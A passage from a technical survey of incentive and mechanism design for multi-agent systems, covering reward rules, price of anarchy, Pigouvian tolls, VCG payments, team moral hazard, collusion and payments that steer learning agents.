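A rule that improves the worst equilibrium can also make the best one worse. If site B in the robot example is worth 5 instead of 6, two robots at A still earn 5.85 each under the best rule, so both now stay there. If they start at different sites, the one at B moves to A. The only equilibrium has both robots at A, where they collect 14 of a possible 19. Under marginal contribution, the robots would split up and collect all 19.

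The loss can be larger with more agents. Suppose 100 agents can all reach one site worth 1,000, and each also has a private site worth 5.8. If all of them choose the big site, the best rule pays each about 5.88. This is more than 5.8, so nobody leaves, and the total is 1,000. The total would be about 1,574 if one agent stayed at the big site and the other 99 went to their own.

The "price of stability" is the total at the best equilibrium divided by the best attainable total. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that, in covering problems where each agent picks one resource, a designer must trade it off against the price of anarchy, which is the same ratio at the worst equilibrium. Any rule of the form v_r f(k) that guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/e at the worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than 1 − 1/e at the best one. Any rule that always keeps the best joint action as an equilibrium can guarantee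 no more than 1/2 at the worst one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues show that this conflict disappears if the agents also receive one number about the system as a whole, roughly the value of the most valuable resource that nobody is covering. The group is then guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible total at the worst equilibrium and all of it at the best equilibrium. Giving every agent the entire group total as its utility does not provide both guarantees.

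### Agents that cannot see one another

An agent can't respond to other agents at a site if it doesn't know they are there. In the example with sites A, B and D, suppose agent 1 has no information about agent 2. It always assumes it is alone, so it compares 1.1 at B with 1 at A and chooses B. No f changes that choice, and the group gets at most 1.2.

Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, show that in covering problems, no rule guarantees more than 1/2 if even one agent's choice is hidden from one other agent. This limit holds even if the designer gives different agents different rules. Marginal contribution still achieves 1/2 as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other. More serious failures of visibility lower the guarantee further. If five of 15 agents can see nobody, while the other ten can see everyone,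 the best possible guarantee is 1/6.

Partial information can also invalidate the argument that agents who revise their choices in turn will reach an equilibrium, because they no longer all respond to the same set of agents. In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025) extend the linear program to any pattern of visibility among agents. They note, however, that some patterns allow problems with no equilibrium in fixed choices, and the guarantee does not apply to those problems.

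A designer who can't predict which links will fail may still do reasonably well. For w(k) = k^d, with d between 0 and 1, Singh and Brown calculated the guarantee when some agents can no longer observe the others but agents keep using the rule that is best under full information. The guarantee stayed close to that of the best rule for the damaged network. They showed this numerically for particular functions and patterns of failure, but have not proved it in general.

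### Which group totals fit

All these guarantees depend on the group total being a sum over resources, where each resource's contribution depends only on its value and the number of agents there. Within that form, the results for diminishing returns are the strongest. Chandan and colleagues give a single procedure that turns any such w into a reward rule with a guarantee of at least 1 − c/e. Here c measures how much less the last agent adds than the first:

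c = 1 − [w(n) − w(n−1)]/w(1).

In a covering problem the last agent adds nothing, so c is 1 and the guarantee is 0.632. If the last agent adds half as much as the first, c is 0.5 and the guarantee rises to about 0.82. The procedure expresses w as a weighted sum of simple functions whose best rules are already known, then combines those rules with the same weights.

Increasing returns are much harder to handle. Suppose each of ten agents can work on its own project, worth 1, or join a shared project worth k² when k agents work on it. If everyone works alone, the total is 10. An agent that switched to the shared project would be alone there, so it would receive f(1), just as it does now. No choice of f gives it a reason to switch, although the total would be 100 if all ten did. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the best possible guarantee for increasing returns is n/w(n), which here is 0.1,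 and that equal split achieves it. Singh and Brown show that a rule that ignores crowding and always gives a reward of v_r achieves it too. That rule doesn't require agents to see one another, so communication failures cannot lower its guarantee.

Many goals can't be written as a sum over resources in which each term depends only on how many agents chose that resource. The value of a report written by several language models, for example, depends on how its parts fit together and which model wrote which part, not just on how many models worked on each section. Vetta proved that some choice of utilities still guarantees at least half of the best total for a broader class of totals, which must have diminishing returns but need not be sums over resources. That guarantee doesn't apply if extra agents make one another's work more valuable, or if the designer can't say in advance how the total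 depends on the agents' choices.

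## Taxes and payments for agents with utilities of their own

Difference utilities and local reward rules work only if the designer writes the agents' utilities. When agents have their own utilities, the designer can still add transfers. Suppose each agent i maximises u_i + t_i, where u_i is its own utility and t_i is a transfer in the same units, positive for a payment and negative for a tax. The designer needs to choose t_i so that u_i + t_i rises whenever the group total does.

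### Charging for harm

Take the common case in which W is the sum of the agents' utilities. When agent i changes its action, it already counts its own gain, so the transfer only has to supply the externality:

Δt_i = Σ_{j≠i} Δu_j.

The agent's payoff then changes by ΔW. An agent pays 3 if it lowers the others' total utility by 3, and receives 3 if it raises that total by 3. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who devised the two-road example.

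When a fraction x of the drivers use the narrow road, one more driver adds x hours to the others' total delay, so the right toll is x, if one unit of money is worth an hour of delay. The travel time and toll on the narrow road then add up to 2x, while the total for the wide road is still 1. Drivers leave the narrow road until the two totals are equal, which happens when x and the toll are both 1/2. The average travel time falls from 1 hour to 3/4 of an hour. Drivers need to know the toll and the travel times, but not that anybody wants to minimise total delay.

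Every driver's cost, including the toll, is still 1. The whole benefit is the toll revenue, which comes to 1/4 per driver. If the designer refunds it equally to all drivers, each ends up with a cost of 3/4. Refunding it only to those who took the narrow road would cancel the toll.

A fixed toll of 1/2 would produce the same split, but the designer would have to work out the best split in advance. If the wide road later took only 0.8 hours, the best share on the narrow road would be 40%. A toll of x would produce that share automatically, while a fixed toll of 1/2 would leave only 30% of drivers on the narrow road.

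The designer can also choose between taxing and subsidising. In the public goods game, a contributed token brings the other three agents a total of 1.2. The designer could pay 1.2 for each token an agent contributes, which would cost it 48 if all four contributed everything. Or it could charge 1.2 for each token an agent keeps, and then everyone contributes and nobody pays anything. Each agent's best choice is the same under both rules, because its payoffs differ by a fixed 12 however much it contributes.

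All of this assumes the designer knows how large the harm is. If some drivers would pay far more than others to save an hour, the right toll depends on what the delayed drivers' time is worth to them, which only they know. The designer could ask them, but drivers who want a clear road have a reason to exaggerate.

### Payments that make honesty pay

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes payments that remove the reason to exaggerate. In its main example, a head office divides a scarce resource among divisions, and each manager reports how productive the resource would be in their division, which only they know. The head office pays each manager the profit it expects all the other divisions to make, given everyone's reports, minus a fixed charge. A manager's own profit plus this payment equals the expected profit of the whole organisation, minus that charge. A false report that wastes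 the resource therefore costs the manager as much as it costs the organisation, so the head office doesn't need to check whether the reports are accurate.

The same idea gives a general procedure for choosing among outcomes. Let v_i(k) be the true value of outcome k to agent i, and let r_i(k) be the value it reports. The designer picks the outcome k* with the highest total reported value and pays agent i

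Σ_{j≠i} r_j(k*) − h_i,

where h_i may depend on the other agents' reports but not on agent i's. The agent ends up with v_i(k*) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(k*) − h_i. If it reports truthfully, the designer's choice of k* makes the first two terms as large as they can be, and the agent cannot affect the third. Honesty is therefore its best policy whatever the others report, which is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium.

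The usual choice for h_i is the highest total the other agents could have had without agent i. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total. This choice makes the procedure the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

Suppose a designer has two identical servers to allocate for a night. Agent A's only job is worth 10 and needs both servers. Agents B and C need one each, for jobs worth 6 and 7. Giving the servers to B and C yields 13, which is more than A's 10.

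| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment to designer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Without B, A would have won the servers, for a total value of 10. With B present, the other agents get only C's 7, so B pays the difference of 3. B cannot lower this price by bidding less, because its own bid does not enter the calculation. If it bids below 3, it loses the server and misses out on a net gain of 3. If its job were worth only 2, a bid of 6 would win it a server at a price of 3, for a loss of 1. B and C each gain 13 − 10 = 3 after payment, which is the amount each adds to the group total. VCG thus uses payments to give agents with their own utilities a kind of difference utility.

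With just one server, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Incentive-based Decentralization* gives another special case, a yes-or-no decision such as whether to build something. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the net value that everyone else placed on the opposite choice.

Even when honest reporting is an agent's best policy, the agent has to work that out. *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, by Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, reviews earlier experiments with people and finds that Groves payments generally did not produce truthful reports, though they usually did better than the other schemes tested. Collusion did not explain the false reports. A designer who relies on VCG with language-model agents should therefore test whether those agents report truthfully.

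### Dividing a team's output

Groves also considered a simpler scheme that pays each manager a fixed share of the organisation's profit. In his model a share of any size works, because the managers have no costs of their own and the decision that maximises the total profit also maximises 5% of it. If agents do have costs from their work, the size of the share matters.

Suppose the output of four agents is the sum of their efforts, and effort e costs an agent e²/2. If they share the output equally, each agent gets back a quarter of what it adds, so it works until its marginal cost, e, reaches 1/4. Total output is then 1, the effort costs 4 × 1/32 = 0.125, and the group is left with 0.875. The group does best when each agent's effort is 1, where an extra unit of effort costs as much as it adds. Output is then 4, the effort costs 2, and the group is left with 2.

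In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström proved that if a rule always divides a team's output exactly among its members, efficient effort by all of them cannot be an equilibrium. The proof in *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) assumes that the designer sees only total output, and that output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, with no increasing returns.

The example shows why. Suppose all four agents put in an effort of 1, and one of them cuts back slightly, so that output falls by 0.01. That agent saves about 0.01 in effort, so its pay must fall by at least about 0.01 to deter it. But the designer cannot tell who cut back, so it must cut everyone's pay by that much, or about 0.04 in all. A rule that always pays out the whole output can reduce total pay by only the 0.01 that output fell.

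The designer can restore full effort by paying each agent the entire output minus a fee of 3. Each agent then keeps everything it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1 whatever the others do. Output is 4, each agent receives 4 − 3 = 1, and the payments add up to the output. Subtracting the cost of its effort leaves each agent with 0.5.

However, the budget balances only if everyone works. If one agent does nothing, output falls to 3, each agent's pay falls to zero, and the designer keeps all 3. The designer therefore gains when an agent shirks, and could secretly offer one agent 1 to stop working. That agent would have 1 instead of 0.5, the designer would gain 2, and the other three would have worked for no pay. The scheme is safer if the forfeited money goes to somebody who cannot influence the agents.

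In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) concludes that the role of someone outside the team is to run payment schemes that don't balance. He suggests that this gives firms with at least partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the workers.

A designer who wants to promise less can pay a bonus for reaching a target, such as 0.9 to each agent if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. If the other three each put in an effort of 1, the fourth gains 0.4 by doing the same. But everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since an agent who reached the target alone would bear an effort cost of 8 for a bonus of 0.9.

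Better information can also solve this problem. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a rule can divide the output exactly and still produce efficient effort if pay can depend on a ranking of the members' efforts, which makes part of their pay a contest. The paper does not require an exact ranking, but how the output should be divided depends on the ranking's precision. With equal shares in the four-agent example, an agent gets back 1/4 of what it adds, so the contest would have to supply the other 3/4.

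### Prices for agents that choose numbers

In VCG, the agents report and the designer decides. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, adapts Groves payments to AI agents that choose their own actions, where each action is a number or a list of numbers. A planner has a formula L for how far the joint action falls short of what it wants. Each agent also has a private cost C_i, which depends only on its own action. The group objective is to minimise L plus all the costs, and each agent's transfer is

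t_i = −L + h_i,

where h_i does not depend on the agent's own action. An agent that maximises t_i − C_i therefore minimises L + C_i. It cannot affect the others' costs, so it also minimises the group's loss, given what the others do.

While the agents adjust their actions, the planner sends each one only a price, which is the rate at which L would fall if the agent raised its action slightly. The planner calculates these prices by backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in neural network training.

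In Grassi's example, two agents should together produce a target amount, say 10. L is the square of the shortfall, agent 1 has a cost of λx₁², and agent 2 has no costs. If both start at zero, each faces a price of 20 and raises its output. When their combined output reaches 10, the price is zero, but agent 1 can still save money by producing less. As it cuts back, a small shortfall appears, the price rises, and agent 2 makes up the difference. Agent 2 ends up producing all 10, which is the best outcome, and the planner never learns λ.

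Grassi proves that the best joint action is the only equilibrium if the group's loss is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. He also proves that agents reach it by taking small enough steps if searching for a better action costs them nothing. If search is costly, they stop nearby. The steps must be small because agents that respond to the same shortfall can overshoot. If a hundred agents with negligible costs each produced 10 at once to close a gap of 10, they would produce 1,000 in total. For a loss like this one, the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to the number of agents, so larger groups need more rounds. To choose the step size, the planner also needs an upper limit on how sharply the agents' private costs curve.

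In simulations with 100 identical agents, these prices led to a loss 9.1 times lower than when each agent bore its own cost and an equal share of L. With five producers who had different costs, the loss was 1.6 times lower. When the loss had several low points, the agents settled at one that was 62% worse than the lowest but 45% better than the result without the prices.

These guarantees are weaker than VCG's. An agent's best action depends on what the others do, and Grassi does not analyse agents that try to manipulate the process, for instance by stopping early so that others do the work. The theory also excludes discrete actions, such as choosing which tool to call or which job to run first, and these make up much of what language-model agents do.

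### Who joins and who pays

A fixed term such as h_i or the team's fee determines whether an agent joins and whether the designer loses money, but it does not change what the agent does after joining. In the four-agent team, the designer loses money if the fee is below 3, and the agents refuse to join if it is above 3.5. Choosing a fee in that range requires some knowledge of the agents' costs. If effort cost e² instead of e²/2, each agent would choose an effort of 1/2 and output would be 2. Each agent would then lose 1.25 at a fee of 3, and the workable range would be 1.5 to 1.75.

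Sometimes no fee can balance the budget without keeping some agents away. Suppose one agent owns a server worth 4 to it, and another has a job for that server worth 10. Under VCG, the buyer pays 4, the server's value to the seller, and the seller receives 10, the job's value to the buyer. Each gains 6, and the designer has to cover the difference of 6 between the two payments. It could charge each agent an entry fee of 3. But if the job were worth only 5, each agent would gain just 1 from the trade, so both would stay away and the group would lose a worthwhile trade. Such conflicts are common, and Grassi cites theorems from 1977 and 1983 showing that efficiency, incentives for honesty, voluntary participation and a balanced budget cannot generally all hold together.

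Participation also depends on what an agent gets by staying out. In the public goods game, a company that stayed out while the other three kept contributing would get 22, more than the 16 it gets by joining them. Governments avoid this problem by making taxes compulsory, and a platform operator can do something similar by excluding agents that do not accept its charges.

### Collusion

Under VCG, agents can still gain by lying together, though none can gain by lying alone. In the two-server example, suppose that the jobs of B and C are worth only 3 each, so A should get both servers for its job worth 10. If B and C both claim 10, they win. The designer then calculates that B's presence does not reduce the others' total, because without B their best total would be 10, and C's claimed value is already 10. The same is true of C, so both get a server for free, and the group total is 6 instead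 of 10.

B couldn't do this alone. If it claimed 10 while C reported honestly, it would win but have to pay 7 for a server worth 3. B needs to trust C to misreport too, which is easiest if the same person owns both agents. A platform that lets users register as many agents as they like is therefore vulnerable to this manipulation.

Payments for effort have the same weakness. When each of the four team members receives the whole output minus 3, an extra unit of effort earns the team 4, although it produces only 1. If the agents can agree on how hard to work, they will each choose an effort of 4. Output is then 16, and each agent receives 13, which leaves it with 5 after the cost of its effort. The designer pays 52 for an output of 16, and the group, including the designer, goes from a gain of 2 to a loss of 16.

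A designer who expects collusion can plan for it. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who work in sequence, share information that the principal lacks and can make deals with one another. In its model, how the surplus is divided among the agents becomes an important tool for the principal.

### A group total that is not the sum of utilities

To make an agent's payoff equal the collective objective W, the designer has to pay it W − u_i, where u_i is the agent's own utility. Groves payments rely on W being the sum of everyone's utilities. The payment is then the other agents' total utility, which the designer can calculate without knowing u_i. For any other W, the designer has to know u_i.

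Suppose the two survey robots belong to companies whose customers pay for the surveys. If both robots are at A, the designer pays each one W − u_i = 14 − 14 = 0, so each has a payoff of 14. A robot that moves to B gets 6 from its customer and 20 − 6 = 14 from the designer, for a total of 20, so one of them moves. But it would stay if its customer secretly paid 30 for site A, since moving would still be worth only 20.

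Ghavidel, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) study the general case of this problem in *Incentive Design in a Distributed Problem with Strategic Agents*. If the designer knows the agents' costs and its own objective has a single best point, payments of this form lead the agents to that point, and every agent prefers to take part. But the payments may be large and may treat similar agents differently. If the agents' costs are private, Ghavidel and colleagues conclude that no scheme can always both achieve the designer's objective and keep the agents willing to take part.

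Even a designer with full knowledge may not be able to afford the goal. For example, a company that loses 8 by moving its robot from A to B will not agree to move for less than 8, but the move adds only 6 to the designer's total. Ghavidel and colleagues prove a related result for agents whose costs do not depend on one another's actions. Each agent can already get its best result alone, so it will change its behaviour voluntarily only if it is paid. The designer therefore cannot also raise enough from the agents to cover its own remaining losses.

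*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, by Yan, Ye and colleagues, works out how much a designer can achieve in a class of games if it has no money of its own and no agent may end up worse off. The designer's taxes and subsidies always add up to zero, so the agents' total payoff after transfers equals the sum of their original utilities. If no agent is to end up below its starting payoff, that sum cannot fall. In the robot example, sending the robots to different sites would lower the sum from 28 to 20, so no such scheme can do it.

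Yan and colleagues prove that, with three or more agents, the regulator can reach the highest W among all joint actions that keep the sum of utilities at or above its starting level. The result is also an equilibrium, and no other joint action would make one agent better off without making another worse off. With two agents, the regulator may only be able to reach a lower W. Whatever one agent pays, the other receives, so a tax that corrects one agent's behaviour also changes how that behaviour affects the other. With three or more agents, the regulator can avoid this by sending the money to a third agent.

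The regulator calculates the target and gradually moves a reference point towards it. It sets a tax or subsidy on each agent's action so that the reference point becomes the agent's best choice, and adds penalties for straying from that point if the agents' behaviour would otherwise be unstable. Lump-sum transfers then compensate the agents that would lose. In a simulated research network of 86 firms, some firms earned less before transfers than they had at the start, but all were better off after transfers.

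A regulator that cares much more about one agent than about the others can fail to benefit that agent by giving its utility a large weight in W. Maximising W may then push the sum of utilities down to its starting level. This leaves no surplus to share, so every agent, including the favoured one, ends up with its original payoff. Yan and colleagues call this the agent priority paradox.

A scheme that protects every agent from loss can still harm others. In another simulation, four competing firms set prices, and W was a weighted sum of their profits. The scheme raised the four prices by 8% to 30%. Each firm kept the same profit, but customers, whose interests were not included in W, paid more.

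The proof assumes that each agent's utility has a single peak in its own action and that agents steadily adjust their actions in the direction that raises their payoff. Once the system settles, no agent is worse off than at the original equilibrium, but some may lose along the way. An agent might still do better by leaving while the others stay, which was the problem with the company that could get 22 by staying out. The regulator does not need to know how fast each agent reacts, but it does need the agents' utility functions to calculate the target, the taxes and the compensation.

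## Learning which payments work when the agents' utilities are unknown

A designer that doesn't know the agents' utility functions can look for useful payments by experimenting. In each round it sets payments, the agents act, and it sees what they did but not how much they gained. It then adjusts the payments for the next round. The agents are learning at the same time, so their behaviour reflects the designer's earlier payments as well as its current ones.

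### Agents with no regret

To guarantee anything, the designer has to assume something about how the agents learn. A common assumption is that they are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned, payments included, by repeating the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Common algorithms keep total regret over T rounds to roughly √T. If an agent can earn at most 1 per round, its total regret after 10,000 rounds will be about 100, or 0.01 per round.

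This is a weak condition. An agent can meet it using only feedback after each round, without knowing its own utility function in advance, and the agents as a group need never reach a Nash equilibrium. But regret is calculated with the designer's past payments held fixed, so it does not account for how different behaviour might have changed those payments.

### Steering towards an equilibrium

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask whether a designer can move no-regret learners to an equilibrium of its choice while its average payment falls to zero, a problem they call steering. In their basic version, the designer already knows the game.

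In the file format example, the two agents get 10 each if both use the new format, 6 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. The designer promises to pay an agent 10 whenever it chooses the new format and the other agent doesn't. The new format now gives an agent 10 whatever the other does, while the old one gives at most 6. Both agents switch to the new format, and from then on the designer owes nothing, because it promised to pay only when their choices differ.

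The general scheme assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. The designer pays 1 to any agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium while somebody else doesn't. The designer also pays a small bonus, α, to any agent that plays its part, in case the agent would otherwise be indifferent. The target action is then better than any other by at least α in every round, so an agent with total regret R can choose something else in at most R/α rounds. A larger bonus reduces departures from the target but costs more. If regret over T rounds grows like √T, the best bonus is about T^(−1/4), and both the average payment and the share of rounds spent off target shrink at that rate. Cutting the average payment to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

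The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is always enough. Some learners could satisfy the no-regret condition by collecting payments until the money ran out and then returning to the old format. Ordinary learners might well keep the new format once both were using it, but the no-regret condition alone doesn't guarantee that.

Steering is harder in games where agents move in sequence and the designer sees only the moves they actually make. The designer might need to pay an agent to change its choice in a situation that rarely comes up, and because the payment would rarely be made, it would have to be very large. No fixed cap on payments works for every such game. If the cap can rise with the number of rounds T, steering still works, but the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8). If the target equilibrium requires agents to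 choose at random, the designer may also have to send them recommendations.

The average payment can fall to zero only because the target is already an equilibrium. Under the original credit rule, keeping the two survey robots at different sites is not an equilibrium, so the designer would have to pay at least 8 every round to keep them there. Temporary payments may therefore be enough to fix a coordination failure, but when a one-shot social dilemma is repeated, the designer has to keep paying.

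### Finding a utility gap

A designer who doesn't know the agents' utilities can search for a payment that works. Suppose the designer wants a robot to survey site B, but the robot's customer secretly pays 30 for a survey of site A and 6 for a survey of site B. The designer knows only that the gap is between 0 and 40, so it offers the robot a payment in the middle of that range for choosing B. The robot's choice shows which half of the range contains the gap, and the designer repeats the process with that half.

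| Payment for going to B | Robot's choice | Conclusion about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | More than 20 |
| 30 | B | Less than 30 |
| 25 | B | Less than 25 |
| 22.5 | A | More than 22.5 |

The smallest payment that changes the robot's choice is 24, the difference between the utilities of its two options. Ten offers would narrow it down to within 0.04. The offers reveal nothing about the absolute utilities, because a customer who paid 130 and 106 would produce the same choices. The designer doesn't need them, though, since an agent's choices depend only on differences.

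This search works if the robot responds at once to each offer. Many learning algorithms instead favour the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Suppose the robot does this and the designer makes each offer for 100 rounds. The offer of 20 puts A ahead by 4 per round, or 400 in all. The offer of 30 then favours B by 6 per round, so the robot switches to B after 67 rounds, and B is 200 ahead by the end. The offer of 25 extends that lead to 300. The offer of 22.5 favours A by 1.5 per round, which is too little to erase B's lead in 100 rounds. The robot therefore keeps going to B, and the designer wrongly concludes that the gap is less than 22.5.

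Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, give a method that works for any no-regret learner. After each round, the designer lowers the payment for the action the agent just took and raises the payments for the others, keeping the sum fixed. While the robot keeps going to A, the payment for A falls and that for B rises. These adjustments stop the agent from earning much more than it would if all its actions were equally good. If the average payments made one action clearly better than the rest, the agent would regret not having repeated it. A no-regret agent's average payments must therefore make all actions about equally good, so the payment for B averages about 24 more than that for A. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

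With several agents, what one agent gains from an action depends on what the others do. The designer therefore studies one agent at a time. It sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays them enough to make obeying worthwhile, which holds their behaviour almost fixed while it measures the remaining agent's utilities. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The proof assumes that each agent has no regret for each signal separately, so that what an agent learned under one signal does not distort its response to another.

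The method is expensive for large groups because the total payment grows with the number of rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to learn all the utilities must grow roughly in proportion to the number of joint actions, which is about a million for twenty agents with two actions each. They leave open whether a designer could steer the agents without learning the whole game.

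### The most a designer can expect

A designer that doesn't know the agents' utilities can't choose a target equilibrium in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead have the designer maximise its own score minus what it pays out. Their benchmark builds on the correlated equilibrium, in which the designer draws a joint action at random and privately tells each agent its part, and no agent can gain by disobeying. In a correlated equilibrium with payments, the designer may also pay the agents, who count the payments when deciding whether to obey.

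If the robots belong to companies, moving one to B costs the designer 8 and adds only 6 to its total, so the designer does better leaving both at A. If a survey of B were worth 10 instead of 6, splitting the robots would leave the designer with 24 − 8 = 16, more than the 14 it gets with both at A. It would then pay 8 every round, and it could toss a coin each time to decide which robot goes to B.

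The designer can't count on doing better than the best correlated equilibrium with payments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues construct no-regret learners against which no sequence of payments and signals beats that equilibrium on average by more than a margin that vanishes as T grows, even if the designer knows every utility. This limit is a worst case over learners, so a designer might do better against an algorithm whose behavior it can exploit.

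A designer that starts without knowing the agents' utilities can still approach the same value. It first learns the utilities, then calculates the best equilibrium for its estimates, and finally steers the agents there with slightly higher payments to cover its errors. The average shortfall shrinks toward zero like T^(−1/4), although with many agents this may take far too long to be useful.

### Agents that look ahead

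An agent that understands how the designer learns may refuse a good offer in order to get a better one later. Suppose the designer tests a payment of 30 on the robot with the gap of 24. If the robot's company accepts, the designer will pay 25 in every later round, and if it refuses, the designer will pay 35. The company gains 6 now and 1 in each later round if it accepts, or nothing now and 11 in each later round if it refuses. If it values each round at 90% of the one before, the extra 10 per round is worth 90 in total, more than the 6 it gives up now, so it refuses.

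The designer can discourage this by waiting before it uses what it has learned. If the answer didn't affect payments until 27 rounds later, the extra 10 per round would be worth about 5.8 today, less than the 6 the company gives up by refusing. A more patient company requires a longer wait. If it valued each round at 99% of the one before, the designer would have to wait about 510 rounds. No wait would be long enough if the company valued all future rounds equally.

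*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses such delays in a difficult setting with one agent. In each round, the agent has a private type that affects what both it and the designer want. The designer announces how it will respond to each type the agent might report, the agent makes a report that may be false, and the designer responds. The agent then takes an action that the designer can't see. The designer observes only the reports, the outcomes and its own rewards, while the agent knows everything, including the designer's algorithm. Contracts that pay an agent according to results are a special case of this setting.

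If what happens in one round cannot affect the designer's rules for the next ℓ rounds, the agent will give up at most

2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

in the current round to influence later ones. Here B is the largest possible reward and γ is the weight the agent gives to each round relative to the one before. The designer doesn't need to know γ. Wu and colleagues use a delay that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of updates, which is eventually long enough for any γ below 1. During the delay, the designer repeats its current rule or uses a dummy rule that ignores the agent's report. It first learns the agent's preferences through a series of binary searches, then looks for the rule that gives it the highest reward.

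The designer's regret is how much less it earns than it would with the best fixed rule against an agent that cares only about the current round. Wu and colleagues prove that expected regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √T(log T)³. The delay adds to regret because the designer has to repeat each rule, even a bad one, through a whole block of rounds. Average regret per round still goes to zero as T grows, but the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the designer can lose at most 1 per round. At a million rounds, (log T)³/√T is about 2.6, so the bound on average regret would exceed that maximum even with a constant of 1. The constant also grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

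### Payments when actions have lasting effects

In the examples so far, the same game repeats, but an agent's action often changes the situation it will face next, as when a factory's emissions build up. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies one designer and one learning agent in this kind of environment. The group total is the sum of their rewards, so payments between them cancel out.

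The designer first uses binary search to find the smallest payment that gets the agent to take each action in each situation. It tests each offer over a batch of episodes and counts how often the agent takes the action. The payment has to cover everything the agent gives up, including later rewards. The designer then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to decide which actions to pay for, counting each payment as a cost. Because the payments make the designer bear the agent's losses, the designer also maximises the group total when it maximises its own net reward.

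Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible group total goes to zero if the agent's average regret goes to zero, exploration reaches every situation often enough, and the batches are long compared with the agent's total regret. But the regret condition covers the whole run, so it seems to allow an agent to carry habits from one batch to the next, as the robot did in the binary search. The result is therefore most convincing for learners that adjust fully within each batch. It also doesn't cover agents that distort their behaviour to raise future payments.

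In Helou's simulation, an agent travels along a line towards a goal. It can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that lowers its own utility but reduces the accumulated pollution. The agent aims only to arrive quickly, while pollution harms the designer. Without payments, a standard reinforcement learner mostly moved fast. With a fixed subsidy for the detour, it took the detour more often, pollution fell, and the group's total utility rose. This shows that a fixed payment can help even if it doesn't depend on the pollution level. But the subsidy was set in advance to offset the agent's loss from the detour, so the simulation doesn't test whether a designer could find the right payment on its own.

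### Incentives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have also built agents that learn what to pay one another. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), an early method from 2020, each agent learns a rule for rewarding the others according to what they do. The agent estimates how a reward would change the recipient's next learning step, and how the recipient's new behaviour would then affect the agent's own return. It then adjusts the rule to increase that return. The agent must therefore be able to observe the others and predict how they learn.

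Other methods use contracts, in which a principal commits to payments that depend on what happens. Helou describes a 2024 method by Ivanov and colleagues in which the agent learns how to behave under the current contract, the principal learns a better contract given that behaviour, and the two steps repeat. With one principal and one agent, the process converges to an equilibrium in which neither would want to change its plan at any stage. Versions with several agents reduced selfish behaviour in the Coin Game, where agents can take coins that belong to others.

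Incentives that work at first may fail when rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma and MATE, a method in which agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value. With the payoffs in the table below, a token must be worth at least 1 to sustain cooperation. If all payoffs are ten times as large, the dilemma is otherwise the same, but the token must be worth at least 10.

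The paper's own method, DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' rewards instead of a fixed token. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its average reward and sends back the result. If one agent defects and gets 0 while the other cooperates and gets −3, the difference is −3. The defector adds this to the reward it learns from and the cooperator subtracts it, so the defector learns from −3 and the cooperator from 0.

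| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Original rewards | Rewards after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0, −3 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | Defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

After the exchange, each agent does better by cooperating, no matter what the other does. This stays true if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. With more than two agents, the penalty depends on the largest disadvantage any neighbour reports, so a defector cannot reduce it by joining a larger group.

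Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in Harvest, where 12 agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. They ran each method 20 times and compared DRIVE with LIO and MATE, with a method that penalises inequality, and with agents that learned without incentives. When rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the Coin Game and Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in the four-agent Coin Game, and MATE in Harvest.

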